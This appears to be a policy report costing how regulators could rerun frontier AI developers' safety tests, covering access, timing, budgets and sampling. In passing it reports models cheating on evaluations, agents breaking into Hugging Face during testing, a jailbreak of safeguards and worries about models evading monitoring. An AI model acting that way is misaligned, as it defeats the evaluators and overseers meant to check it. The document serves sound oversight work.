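Charnock and colleagues distinguish three levels of access to a model. With black-box access, a tester sends requests and reads the responses. With grey-box access, the tester also sees some of the model's internal workings, such as the probability it gave to each possible next token. With white-box access, the tester can inspect everything inside the model and retrain it. A rerun normally needs only black-box access, but ordinary customers don't get everything a rerun requires.

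Above all, the regulator needs the version of the model that produced the developer's score. It often also needs a version without safeguards, to tell whether the model can't answer or is refusing to. On OpenAI's questions about failed laboratory procedures, GPT-6 Astra scored 48%, but 63% after an adjustment for refusals. The version without safeguards doesn't always score higher. On a test of predicting how mutations affect a protein, it scored 0.35, while the normal version scored 0.40, the figure OpenAI reported. A regulator that had only the version without safeguards might have accused OpenAI of exaggerating.

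The regulator needs the developer's scaffold and settings too. For example, OpenAI and Anthropic both report results on ExploitGym, but OpenAI capped the tokens and Anthropic capped the time.

Finally, a regulator needs the model's visible reasoning and full logs of the attempts, because a score can depend heavily on how cheating is counted. METR (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on METR's software tasks more often than any public model METR had tested with the same scaffold. METR estimated the length of task that the model completes half the time at about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, 71 hours if METR discarded those attempts, and more than 270 hours if cheating counted as success. METR didn't consider any of these a robust measurement. To compare its score with the developer's, a regulator has to see how the developer classified such attempts, which requires the developer's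 logs as well as its own.

For that evaluation, OpenAI gave METR the final version of the model, a version without safeguards, the raw reasoning and a guide to setting up its scaffold. Apart from the developer's own logs, that is most of what a rerun requires. In return, METR signed a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the text. METR writes that the review did not change its conclusions. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that relied on secret information, and METR warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

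Charnock and colleagues propose three standard levels of access, each giving deeper access to the model and more information about it than the last. Reproduction doesn't fit any of them well because it requires only the simplest kind of access to the model but nearly everything the developer knows about its own tests, including full transcripts, which belong to the highest level. Somewhat deeper access could still save time, because a tester who can see the probabilities of the model's answers can reach the same precision with fewer attempts.

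### When the model changes late

Developers often keep working on a model while outsiders test it. More training can change the model's abilities or what it refuses to do, and a new filter can change what users are able to get from it. The outsiders' results then describe a different version from the one released.

AISI staff took six hours to find a way past GPT-5.5's safeguards, and it worked on every malicious hacking request OpenAI had flagged. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but according to The Decoder, AISI couldn't verify the final version because of a configuration problem. The public therefore has no independent evidence on whether the updates fixed the problem.

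A late change can also be a good sign, because the developer may have fixed something the testers found. Banning such changes during the window would make the results tidier but leave the model less safe. A longer window makes the problem worse, since a model can change a lot in 20 business days.

A less demanding precaution is to reserve some time for the final version. If the regulator has already run all 78 hacking tasks, it can repeat a random half of them on the new version, with ten attempts at each. With 50 attempts running at once, this takes one to two days and would detect a change of about 6 percentage points (estimates on the same assumptions as before). For safeguards, the regulator should first repeat the attacks that succeeded, because that is the quickest way to test a repair.

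### Who can demand access

In the United States, access is mostly voluntary. In May 2026, the Commerce Department's testing center signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*. The center also renegotiated its 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. The agreements let the government test models before and after release. Lawrence Chan, the former METR researcher, told Axios in July that testers who depend on voluntary access have to stay on the companies' good side, and he blamed that dependence for the short windows and limited connections.

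Executive Order 14409, from June 2026, adds a more specific arrangement for hacking, which the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) describes. Security agencies build a classified test of hacking ability. If a model exceeds a classified threshold, the government asks the developer to make it available for up to 30 days before the first release to "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. This is about as long as the EU code's 20 business days, but it is a maximum, and developers choose whether to take part. The arrangement would not cover a model that is dangerous only in biology.

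The federation objects that the director of the National Security Agency both helps set the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes. It proposes that federally funded research centers assess the standard. These centers already have secure buildings and staff with security clearances, so using them would also spare the government some of the most expensive preparation.

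The European Union has the strongest legal right to access. Its AI Office enforces the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, and on August 2, 2026, it gained the powers described in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026). Under Article 92, the office can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can demand access to the model and its source code. Under Article 101, a company that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Christoph puts 3% at more than €9 billion for Alphabet, Google's parent company.

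But the office can use Article 92 only if the documents it has requested are insufficient or its scientific panel raises an alert about a serious risk. An approaching release doesn't trigger it. The article is therefore better suited to investigating a doubtful result than to rerunning the tests of every new model.

Britain relies on the companies' cooperation, and in autumn 2026 it temporarily lost some of that cooperation. Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on September 1 without giving AISI early access, although similar American organizations had received it, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. Later that month, news broke that the White House had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to keep new models from AISI until the US government had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026)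 reports an official's explanation that the government wanted to secure American systems first.

The administration then reversed the request, the Telegraph reported on October 11. Neither the companies nor the president's representatives had commented when The Straits Times published *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). Access seems to have resumed, because AISI has since tested a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2.

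The interruption lasted about six weeks from the launch of Mythos 5.1. At the earlier figures of $350,000 per employee and 46 working weeks a year, a team of ten would cost an estimated $460,000 over that time. The team could use the time to build tasks, but a regulator without a right of access has to keep paying specialists to evaluate models that may not arrive.

### The developers' case

Developers have reasonable objections to longer windows and deeper access, most obviously the delay. Anthropic released the successor to Mythos 5.1 after about ten weeks, so a four-week wait before each release would take up two fifths of the cycle if nothing else happened in that time. But outside testing can overlap with the developer's own tests, so only the extra days delay the release. Even those days may be hard to justify for a minor update, and Charnock and colleagues suggest that basic access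 could be enough for one.

Giving testers access could also expose company secrets. A tester who sees the probabilities behind a model's answers may be able to work out its size and parts of its design. Testers who work with several companies could unintentionally carry technical knowledge from one to another. Charnock and colleagues think safeguards such as accounts that expire automatically can probably control these risks, as they do in other industries.

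The security objection has become stronger in the past year. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during testing, OpenAI encrypted Astra's files and added monitoring that alerts staff who can stop a run. Each outside tester with an unguarded model is another place where something similar could happen, and agents have already misbehaved in tests at one of Anthropic's partners and at AISI. Keeping the model on the developer's servers protects it from theft but doesn't contain an agent whose tools run on the tester's machines. A developer could fairly insist that a regulator meet the same security standards as the developer's own staff, even though this raises the regulator's costs.

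Outside testing also takes up developer employees' time. A standard agreement and a single contact person would reduce this, and a regulator that reruns only a sample of the tests would have fewer questions.

### Testing earlier, later or from inside

Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, argues that testing should take place during training, because a capable model with bad goals could do harm before its release. The break-in at Hugging Face supports his argument because it happened during pre-release testing. OpenAI now requires its own alignment tests before staff can use models such as Astra internally, and outsiders could test at the same point. This would give them weeks to fix their tasks and find a good scaffold. But the model would be unfinished, and the developer would not yet have published any results to reproduce. Early testing would therefore help a regulator prepare for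 a rerun and catch dangers sooner, but the regulator would still need a few days with the final version.

After release, the model has stopped changing, or at least each version stays in use for longer, and testing doesn't delay a launch. The developer's figures may also be more reliable by then. OpenAI corrected Astra's results on a set of medical benchmarks 19 days after publishing the system card, because it had configured the benchmarks wrongly. A regulator that had rerun them before the launch could have spent its week trying to match a wrong number. A regulator testing after release would still need the version without safeguards and the settings, which it can't buy as an ordinary customer.

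If regulators wait until after release to rerun tests, people can already misuse the model. A gradual release reduces this risk. Mowshowitz noted at the time, in *GPT-5.6*, that OpenAI rolled out GPT-5.6 over several weeks and at first admitted only users whom the White House had approved. Regulators could sensibly rerun a sample of the most dangerous tests before release and the rest afterwards. If the later tests reveal a misreported score, the regulator can still penalize the company. If they reveal an unexpected danger, the developer can tighten the safeguards, but only if it hasn't published the model's weights.

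The newest proposal is to place evaluators inside the company. *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announces that Anthropic has given six METR employees access similar to its own staff's, and compares them to the examiners who work inside banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors, each with an agreed scope. The assessors publish independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

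Residents can see the logs, learn the settings and follow a model through training, so their work doesn't have to fit into the last week before release. They can also examine things that outside tests can't. METR wrote of GPT-5.6 Sol that an ordinary pre-release evaluation can't establish whether a model has merely learned to evade the company's monitoring, because establishing this requires deep access to internal systems.

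Unlike bank examiners, who work for a public authority with legal powers, METR and the others are there by agreement with the companies. People who spend years inside a company may also come to share its view of the risks. METR's presence in both arrangements suggests that few organizations can do this work. A regulator could avoid relying on the companies' agreement by sending its own staff. Six residents at a company would cost about $2.1 million a year, or $6.3 million for Anthropic, Google and OpenAI together (estimates, at $350,000 per person).

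## An estimate for one model release, in full and in part

The price of checking one release depends mainly on how much the regulator tries to check. The estimates below cover three scopes:

- **A, a spot check.** The regulator reruns five results from the system card: four question sets and a random half of the 78 hacking tasks.
- **B, a rerun of the decisive tests.** The regulator reruns the tests that bear most directly on whether the model is safe to release. In Anthropic's September system card, those are roughly the 24 tests of biology and chemistry, AI research, hacking, and safeguards against hacking misuse.
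- **C, a full reproduction.** The regulator reruns all 50 or so safety tests, does its own elicitation, writes new tasks and runs a laboratory trial with people.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, distinguishes assessments that confirm a developer's findings, for example by replicating its tests, from assessments that probe its safety claims by other methods. Scopes A and B include only the first kind, while scope C includes both.

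All amounts in the tables are estimates. Each staff member costs $350,000 for a year of 46 working weeks, or about $7,600 a week. IFP, an American think tank, gets the same yearly figure by multiplying the top salary on the ordinary federal pay scale, $195,200, by 1.8 to cover overheads. The monitoring row covers only the hacking tests. It includes a second model that reads the agents' new text, at about 35% of the cost of the agents' tokens, and two people on duty day and night.

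| Scope A | Low | High | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing | $6,000 | $47,000 | Half the hacking tasks, ten attempts each; four question sets at $200 to $400 |
| Test material | $0 | $0 | The developer's tasks |
| Staff | $53,000 | $99,000 | 7 to 13 person-weeks |
| Monitoring | $7,000 | $30,000 | One to three days |
| **Total** | **$66,000** | **$176,000** | |
| Duration | 2 weeks | 3 weeks | Four people |

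For scope B, the regulator can rerun only 23 of the 24 tests, because one needs Anthropic's internal records. The four hacking tests cost $10,000 to $98,000 each in tokens. The three AI research tests range from $5,500 for a single pass of MLE-Bench to $76,000 for eight passes of PaperBench. The other 16 each cost between $400, for a question set, and $8,700, for eight runs of an expensive agent benchmark.

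| Scope B | Low | High | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing | $63,000 | $759,000 | 23 tests |
| Test material | $0 | $240,000 | High: 30 week-long tasks to replace a test the developer can't hand over |
| Staff | $388,000 | $829,000 | 51 to 109 person-weeks |
| Monitoring | $48,000 | $274,000 | One to four weeks |
| **Total** | **$0.5 million** | **$2.1 million** | |
| Duration | 4 weeks | 9 weeks | Twelve people |

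The staff range assumes 5 to 11 person-weeks for each of the seven hacking and AI research tests, as in the earlier estimate without elicitation, and guesses 1 to 2 for each of the others. A team of 12 could consist of five engineers, two hacking specialists, two biologists, two transcript readers and a statistician. If they work for six weeks, the bill is:

**12 specialists × 6 weeks = 72 person-weeks**

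**72 ÷ 46 × $350,000 = about $548,000**

Dividing by 52 weeks would give about $485,000, but staff don't work all 52. Neither figure includes elicitation, which would add 14 to 21 person-weeks for the seven agent tests.

| Scope C | Low | High | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing | $0.17 million | $1.66 million | All 50 tests, the agent tests twice, and the new tasks |
| New tasks | $0.96 million | $2.96 million | 30 week-long tasks with human baselines; high adds 20 unpublished software flaws |
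| Laboratory trial | $1.9 million | $3.2 million | 153 to 500 participants |
| Staff | $0.75 million | $1.51 million | 99 to 198 person-weeks |
| Monitoring | $0.10 million | $0.55 million | Twice scope B |
| **Total** | **$3.9 million** | **$9.9 million** | |
| Duration | A year or more | | Mostly the trial |

No developer will wait a year for a trial, so the regulator would have to prepare the tasks and the trial in advance and use them for whatever models come out. If the tasks and the trial were each used for 12 releases, scope C would cost $1.3 million to $4.2 million per release.

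### A year of releases

Suppose six developers each release four models a year, and the regulator applies scope B to all of them:

**6 × 4 × 72 = 1,728 person-weeks**

**1,728 ÷ 46 = about 38 people**

Those 38 people would cost about $13 million a year before any computing.

Four releases a year is too low an estimate for the busiest companies. The online list *Anthropic models* has 11 models newer than Claude Opus 4.5 and omits two more, Claude Mythos Preview and Fable 5.2, for a total of 13. All 13 belong to 2026, since systems-analysis.ru's *Anthropic's large language models* dates Opus 4.5 to November 2025 and its first successor to February 2026. The count treats Fable and Mythos as one release when they share a system card, as they did for version 5. If all six developers had released as many models, the regulator would have faced 78 releases and needed 122 people.

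However, only about five of the 13 were Anthropic's most capable model when they came out: Opus 4.6, Mythos Preview, and Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2. OpenAI had at least four main releases in the year, from GPT-5.5 to GPT-6.2. So four per developer is a fair assumption if the regulator reserves scope B for each company's strongest models, and it could still spot-check the rest. For Anthropic, five full reruns and eight spot checks would take about 440 person-weeks, or ten people, compared with 20 people for 13 full reruns.

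An average also understates the staff needed in the busiest weeks. The newsletter codingwithroby counted five frontier models that shipped or came back online between July 1 and July 16, 2026. Assigning a team of 12 to each would take 60 people. Claude Fable 5 was returning after a government suspension and might not have needed a new rerun, but the other four would still have required 48 people. A regulator with 38 people would have had to delay a launch, shrink its teams or skip a model.

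### What moves the total most

The next table starts from middle values for scope B: $548,000 for staff, $220,000 for computing and $115,000 for monitoring per release. At 24 releases a year, the total is about $21 million a year. Each row changes one input.

| Input | Change | Yearly total (estimate) |
|---|---|---|
| Releases tested | 24 to 78 | $21 million to $69 million |
| Computing per release | $63,000 to $759,000 | $17 million to $34 million |
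| Person-weeks per release | 51 to 109 | $17 million to $28 million |
| New tasks to replace missing ones | None to $240,000 per release | $21 million to $27 million |
| Yearly cost per employee | $350,000 to $464,000 | $21 million to $25 million |
| Monitoring per release | $48,000 to $274,000 | $20 million to $25 million |

The number of releases affects the total cost most, and the regulator partly controls it by choosing which models to retest. For a single release, the computing cost is the least certain item. About half of its range comes from not knowing whether agents will finish the hacking tasks early or use up their token budgets.

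### Other published figures

Few organizations have published what an outside check costs. The closest match is IFP's proposal for the US Commerce Department's testing center, then called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). IFP thinks a well-equipped center would need $13.7 million a year for the staff who monitor AI progress and run evaluations, enough for 39 people at $350,000 each. The agreement with the estimate of 38 is partly luck, because IFP's team would also study foreign AI and work with intelligence agencies. Both estimates also use the same yearly cost per person.

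The two estimates differ on computing costs. IFP budgets 8% of staff and overhead costs for computing. At that rate, a team of 38 would have about $48,000 per release, less than even the low figure for scope B. IFP also expects tests to last many years before they need major updates. That seems much too optimistic, since hacking tests from this year are already too easy for leading models, and it understates the cost of new tasks.

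The higher figure in the table, $464,000 per person-year, is based on the funding sought by AVERI, a nonprofit that OpenAI's former policy chief, Miles Brundage, set up to promote independent audits. Fortune (2026) reported in January that AVERI wanted $13 million to cover 14 staff and two years of operations. Dividing that by 28 person-years gives $464,000, which covers all of AVERI's other expenses as well as pay.

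METR's investigation of the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face used about $400,000 in API credits, according to The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026), and took six days instead of the planned two. The model GPT-5.6 Sol read the records of about 1,200 agents, so the cost was roughly $330 per agent. At that rate, reading the 780 hacking attempts would cost $260,000, about eight times the $31,000 in the earlier monitoring estimate. METR's investigators needed a closer reading than a routine check does, because they were looking for motives and coordination in more than 70,000 messages. Still, the monitoring figures above could easily be too low.

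NTIA, an agency of the US Commerce Department, quotes an older estimate from the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, that AI audits cost "hundreds of thousands of dollars". It also cites another group's view that the costs are modest compared with the cost of developing the system. Both can be true, because Scope B would probably cost around $0.9 million, which is a lot for a small company and very little for one that spends billions on computing.

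*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) provides the best comparison for the time needed. It proposes four levels of assurance. At the lowest, auditors spend a few weeks running their own tests and largely rely on what the company tells them for the rest. At the second, they spend months, read internal documents, interview staff and reproduce a sample of the company's evaluations. Scope B takes four to nine weeks and reruns more tests than the second level requires, but leaves out the documents and interviews. A regulator that wanted those too should expect to need several months.

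### Checking a random sample

A regulator that can't afford scope B for every release can rerun a sample of the results. Suppose a system card contains 100 results, 5 of them are wrong, and the regulator picks 20 at random to rerun. It misses every wrong result only if all 20 picks come from the 95 correct ones. If C(95, 20) is the number of ways to choose 20 results from 95, then:

**chance of picking at least one wrong result = 1 − C(95, 20) ÷ C(100, 20) = 68%**

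| Results rerun, out of 100 | 1 wrong | 5 wrong | 10 wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 42% | 67% |
| 20 | 20% | 68% | 90% |
| 40 | 40% | 93% | Over 99% |

Sampling finds widespread problems well but often misses a single false number. Mistakes with a common cause are the easiest to find. If one faulty scaffold has spoiled 20 of the 100 results, rerunning just five gives the same 68% chance of including at least one of them.

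These are the chances of picking a wrong result to rerun, and noise lowers the chance of detecting the error. If the developer and the regulator each make ten attempts at each of 78 tasks, the margin of error for comparing their runs is about 4 percentage points. If the developer's figure is wrong by exactly 4 points, the rerun will detect the error only half the time, and the chance of catching at least one of the five wrong results falls from 68% to 41%. With a single attempt per task, the margin is 13 points and the chance falls to about 9% (estimates). A regulator with a fixed budget may therefore do better to rerun ten results with ten attempts per task than 40 results with one.

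Noise also produces false alarms. If all 20 results are correct and the regulator uses a 95% margin for each, there is a 64% chance that at least one will look wrong. More reruns by the regulator can't remove the noise in the developer's original run, so the regulator needs the developer's logs, or several fresh runs by the developer, before it makes an accusation.

### Choosing which results to rerun

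Regulators who choose results to reproduce at random are as likely to check a score on a medical quiz as a score that decides whether a model crosses a danger threshold. A developer that misreports on purpose has most to gain from falsifying the threshold scores. Suppose 20 of the 100 results are threshold scores, and the five wrong results are either all among those 20 or all among the other 80.

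| How the regulator picks 20 results | Chance of picking a wrong one if all five are decisive | If none is decisive |
|---|---|---|
| At random from all 100 | 68% | 68% |
| The 20 decisive ones | 100% | 0% |
| Ten decisive and ten others, at random within each group | 98% | 50% |

The mixed sample is probably the best choice. With it, a regulator would almost always catch deliberate misreporting of the results that matter, and would still have an even chance of finding ordinary mistakes, which can occur in any result. Most people would not have listed OpenAI's wrongly configured medical benchmarks among the decisive tests, for example. The random part also protects the regulator if it misjudges which results are decisive.

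The regulator should announce its choice only after the developer has handed over all its results. Each false figure then has a 20% chance of a rerun in a random sample of 20. For a developer that cares only about money, lying doesn't pay if:

**fine > gain from the false result ÷ chance of exposure**

If a false result is worth $10 million to the developer, the fine has to exceed $50 million to deter it, or $100 million if noise hides half of the false results. If the regulator names the 20 results beforehand, the chance of catching a false result among the other 80 drops to zero, and no fine is large enough. Keeping the choice secret costs the regulator nothing, but the developer must then keep the model version, settings and logs for all 100 results because it can't know which ones it will need.

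Brundage and colleagues include regular unannounced inspections of companies only in their highest level of assurance, which they don't expect to be feasible before late 2027. Surprise reruns are much simpler, and a regulator could start with the next release. But it could only rerun tests whose results appear in the system card, so a developer could avoid a rerun by leaving out a result it disliked. The regulator could learn of the omission only from logs of everything the developer ran, or from staff inside the company.

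A regulator can also use spot checks to decide which models get more attention. AISI described a similar plan in its first year: a light, automated round for each area, followed by one or two weeks of manual work if the results were concerning or surprising, and then several weeks of expert probing if necessary. If a regulator spot-checked all 24 releases and a quarter of them went on to scope B, the yearly bill would be about $8 million instead of $21 million (estimate). However, a light test may clear a model that a thorough one would have flagged, and AISI called it an open question how often that happens.

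### Sharing logs

Every Eval Ever, a project of the EvalEval Coalition, is a standard format for evaluation records. Hugging Face says its programs check records and convert them from common testing software, including Inspect, which AISI wrote and uses. A developer's records in this format would show a regulator the settings it needs, such as the token budget, without weeks of correspondence. If that halved the two to three person-weeks of installing and matching for each of the seven agent tests in scope B, it would save $53,000 to $80,000 per release (estimate).

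Hugging Face argues that using each expensive result twice would save more than every method of shortening tests combined. That may be right for researchers who want to know how good a model is. But a regulator that uses the developer's records instead of running the tests itself is doing a reanalysis, and can't detect invented records or runs that the developer withheld. Third-party results are more useful to a regulator, if the third party tested the same version of the model.

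### Joint testing by several countries

Nine countries and the European Union belong to a network of government testing institutes, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. If three institutes divided the 24 releases equally, each would need about 13 people for scope B instead of 38 (estimate).

So far the network has published three joint exercises, all on how to test and none meant to check a developer's results before a release. The third, from July 2025, had one part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information and another on hacking. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) explains that test results were not its main focus because agent testing was so new. Three members, including the EU's AI Office, ran the hacking tests, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing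 exercise* (2025). The United States didn't take part. In July 2026 the network met in Seoul and AISI published its document on best practice.

The exercises pooled skills that no institute has alone. The part on fraud and leaks covered nine languages, and Kenya contributed new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation. But Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, found that the institutes leading each exercise also ran the models and built the analysis tools, and found no record of Kenya or Canada running a model in any of the three. The automated judges were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, and the people best placed to notice their errors had the least control over them. The records can't show whether Kenya and Canada chose their roles, but a country that only translates and annotates doesn't gain the ability to repeat the test.

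If governments divide the models among themselves, each gives up direct evidence about most of them. Each has to trust its partners' work, and loses a partner's work if that partner loses access. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported such a threat to AISI's access in September, before the White House reversed its request. Two institutes that rerun the same test on the same model get much stronger evidence than one, but they save nothing. An international body with its own right of access could avoid some of these problems. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called in September for mandatory testing and possibly such a body.

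### Rerunning tests only after large changes

Many releases are updates to existing models. Of eight recent documents on OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page, four were addenda or updates. A regulator could save most of the cost of scope B by skipping such updates.

Deciding what counts as large is difficult. When OpenAI updated GPT-5.6 in August, it judged that neither new version reached its threshold for concern about AI self-improvement and kept the same safeguards. If a regulator accepts such judgments, the company decides whether its own model gets tested. AISI has suggested triggers that an outsider can observe, such as a model that beats the previous best on general benchmarks, a new tool like web search, a longer context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once) or the option for customers to train the model further. AISI also counts outside events as triggers, because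 a new agent framework can make an old model more capable.

Small changes can also add up. Five updates that each raise a hacking score by 3 points would all fall within a 4-point margin, but together they would raise the score by 15. The regulator can catch this by comparing each update with the last version it tested fully rather than the one just before. It should also repeat the safeguard tests after every update, since a minor change to a filter can undo a protection without affecting the model's abilities. These tests are often cheap. For the August update, OpenAI ran its safety tests at the lowest reasoning settings, where models use far fewer tokens.

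### Watching the developer's own run

A regulator could also send staff to watch while the developer runs its tests. Two observers for three weeks would cost an estimated $46,000, and the developer would pay for computing, machines and security. The observers could see which model version the developer loaded, count the runs and check that nobody changed the scoring afterwards. That would rule out invented results and make it hard to leave out an unfavorable run.

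But the developer might have already tried several scaffolds and chosen the one that made a dangerous ability look weakest, and the run would still look normal to observers. Any flaws in the test's design would also affect their findings, and they would depend on the developer's tools to see what was happening. METR had that problem in the Hugging Face investigation, where OpenAI supplied both the credits and the model that read the logs. The investigators couldn't rule out that the model had misled them.

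Observers can reduce these risks at little cost by choosing the tasks on the day and bringing a few that the developer has never seen. They also need to confirm that the model being tested is the one released to the public. Brundage and colleagues suggest using a statistical signature to check this. The observers could record the model's answers to a fixed set of prompts during the run and compare them with the released model's answers.

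## What government testing institutes can afford

Rerunning the decisive safety tests (scope B) on 24 releases a year would take about 38 people and $21 million. The UK's AISI has about four times that budget, while CAISI, the US Commerce Department's testing center, has less than half of the $21 million. The EU AI Office has enough staff, but they also have to enforce the EU AI Act's other rules on general-purpose models. All three do much more than test new releases, so none could spend its whole budget on reruns.

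### Britain's AI Security Institute

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Annual Report and Accounts 2025–26* (2026) lists £240 million for the AI Security Institute (AISI) over the four financial years from 2026–27 to 2029–30, an average of £60 million a year. AISI's website puts its funding at £66 million per financial year. The website figure may predate the settlement or include money from outside the department's research budget, which supplies the £240 million. AISI therefore has between $80 million and $89 million a year, at the rate of about $1.34 to the pound used in Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

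HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026), published in October, promises AISI another £120 million for testing and research. If AISI spends this evenly over the last three years of the settlement, its budget will rise to an estimated £100 million ($134 million) a year.

Neither yearly figure separates testing from research, but AISI's output gives a rough idea of the split. The department says AISI has tested more than 30 of the most advanced models, or about one a month between its opening in November 2023 and March 2026. If each had taken the 72 person-weeks of scope B, the work would have occupied about 20 people (estimate), or a fifth of AISI's technical staff of just over 100. Many tests were surely smaller, since AISI had only three working days with Claude Opus 4.6. Most of its money therefore probably goes on research, support staff and the design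 of new tests.

The list of research areas on AISI's website supports this. Work on hacking, safeguards, autonomy and influence over people consists largely of measuring models, while work on alignment, controlling misaligned models and society's resilience is mostly a search for solutions. AISI also puts more than £15 million into grants for outside researchers, which would take up about 6% of its annual budget if paid over four years, or 23% if paid in one.

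AISI has priority access to public computing worth more than £1.5 billion, far more than the roughly $220,000 that scope B needs for each release. But these machines are of little use for rerunning tests on Claude or GPT models, which run on their developers' computers, so AISI still has to buy tokens from the developer or get them free. AISI can use the public machines for models that anyone can download, for the second models that grade answers and watch agents, and for its own research.

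Under the October package, OpenAI and Anthropic will give up to £200 million in credits to a new AI Biosecurity Lab, which will use AI to detect biological threats. At list prices, £200 million would pay for about 50 years of scope B's computing (estimate), but the credits are not for testing the companies' own models. If developers gave AISI credits on a similar scale, tokens would stop being a constraint, but AISI would depend on the companies it tests for computing as well as access.

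Scope B for 24 releases would take about a quarter of AISI's current budget. Scope C, the full reproduction with new tasks and a laboratory trial, would cost an estimated $31 million to $101 million a year for the same 24 releases, if each set of tasks and each trial served 12 of them. AISI could afford the lower amount if it cut its research heavily, but it could not afford the higher amount.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) also has no power to make a company take part. According to Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025), a member of Parliament or peer asked whether the government would give the institute binding regulatory functions, and the minister replied by describing its scientific research. Computer Weekly reported that the government said in July 2026 it would move AISI into the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet. The move may give AISI's requests more weight,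 but it would not give AISI a right of access.

### The American center

Congress gave the US center $10 million for fiscal year 2026, the same as in each of the two years before, according to FedScoop. That amount is a maximum. Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations Tech Funding in Commerce, Justice and Science Bill* quotes the agreement, which sets aside "no less than" $55 million for AI work at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the center's parent, but "up to" $10 million of it for the center. NIST's whole appropriation was $1.85 billion, according to a letter from the advocacy group ARI (2026) asking Congress for more.

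The center also received a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, spread over fiscal years 2025 and 2026, so IFP puts the center's 2026 budget at about $15 million. Fiscal 2026 ended in September, so unless other money has replaced the loan, the center now has about a third less to spend than last year.

Its 2027 budget is still undecided. The president's request would raise it from $11 million to $28 million, according to *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026). IFP gives $27 million, but the budget slides are probably the better source because they come from NIST. The same request would cut NIST's laboratory programs by 14% overall, and the House's draft would cut them slightly more, so any increase for the center would come out of other laboratories' budgets.

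The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released its own drafts on November 12. According to the Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*, negotiations over the final amounts continue, and a temporary funding law expires on December 11. Such laws normally hold agencies to roughly the previous year's rate of spending, or about $10 million a year for the center.

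A separate House bill would make the center permanent. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that the bill authorizes $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032, though Congress would still have to provide the money each year. Jay Obernolte, the bill's sponsor, thinks the center will need closer to $100 million. He proposed an amendment for that amount in June but withdrew it because nobody could yet say exactly what the center would need. Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, said she would have supported the amendment.

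The table shows what each amount would buy. The staff numbers are estimates based on IFP's cost per employee and its allowances for overheads, contracts and computing. The last column compares the $21 million for 24 reruns with the center's whole budget.

| Proposal | Yearly budget | Staff it would pay for (estimate) | Scope B as a share of the budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current appropriation | $10 million | 22 | 210% |
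| House bill | $20 million | 44 | 105% |
| IFP's "limited" center | $26 million | 57 | 81% |
| President's request for 2027 | $28 million | 62 | 75% |
| IFP's "equipped" center | $84 million | 185 | 25% |
| Obernolte's figure | $100 million | 220 | 21% |

With its current $10 million, the center could rerun the decisive tests on about 11 releases a year if it did nothing else. The cheaper plan from the earlier estimates, spot-checking every release and fully retesting a quarter of them, would cost about $8 million. The center could pay for that only by giving up nearly all its work on standards and on Chinese models.

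By May 2026 the center had completed more than 40 evaluations. Even if it had spent all its funding to that point on them, they would have cost less than $1 million each on average (estimate). So a small institute can test many models, though presumably not in much depth.

The center has since had problems that its appropriation doesn't explain. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story from November, reports that the center has lost staff and stopped publishing its research. The government hired a director in April and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has been acting director since. Two former officials said the White House had recently asked the center to report to it informally. Critics fear the arrangement could lead officials to soften the findings, while others hope it will bring the center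 more prominence and money.

The loss of published reports makes reproduction much less useful to the public. If a regulator confirms or contradicts a developer's score but tells only the White House, the public has no more reason to trust or doubt the system card than before.

The House bill would give the center no power to demand a model. The House Science Committee's *Chairman Babin Applauds Committee Passage of Bipartisan AI Legislation* describes the center's work with industry as voluntary.

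### The EU AI Office

The EU AI Office had more than 140 employees in spring 2026, but most did not work on the safety of advanced models. In *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*, Pisonero Hernández quotes the Commission's figure of just over 40 people in the safety unit, most with technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity.

By August, the safety unit and the unit for regulation and compliance had a combined 71 people, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*. The Commission expected to add about 40 posts in 2027, for a total of about 111. Pour Demain, a think tank, has called for 160 supervisory staff by 2030. Alessandro Abate of the University of Oxford has filled the long-vacant post of lead scientific adviser, and a panel of 60 independent experts now supports the office.

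At $350,000 each, the 71 employees would cost an estimated $25 million a year. The true cost is probably much lower because the office pays less than $350,000 per employee.

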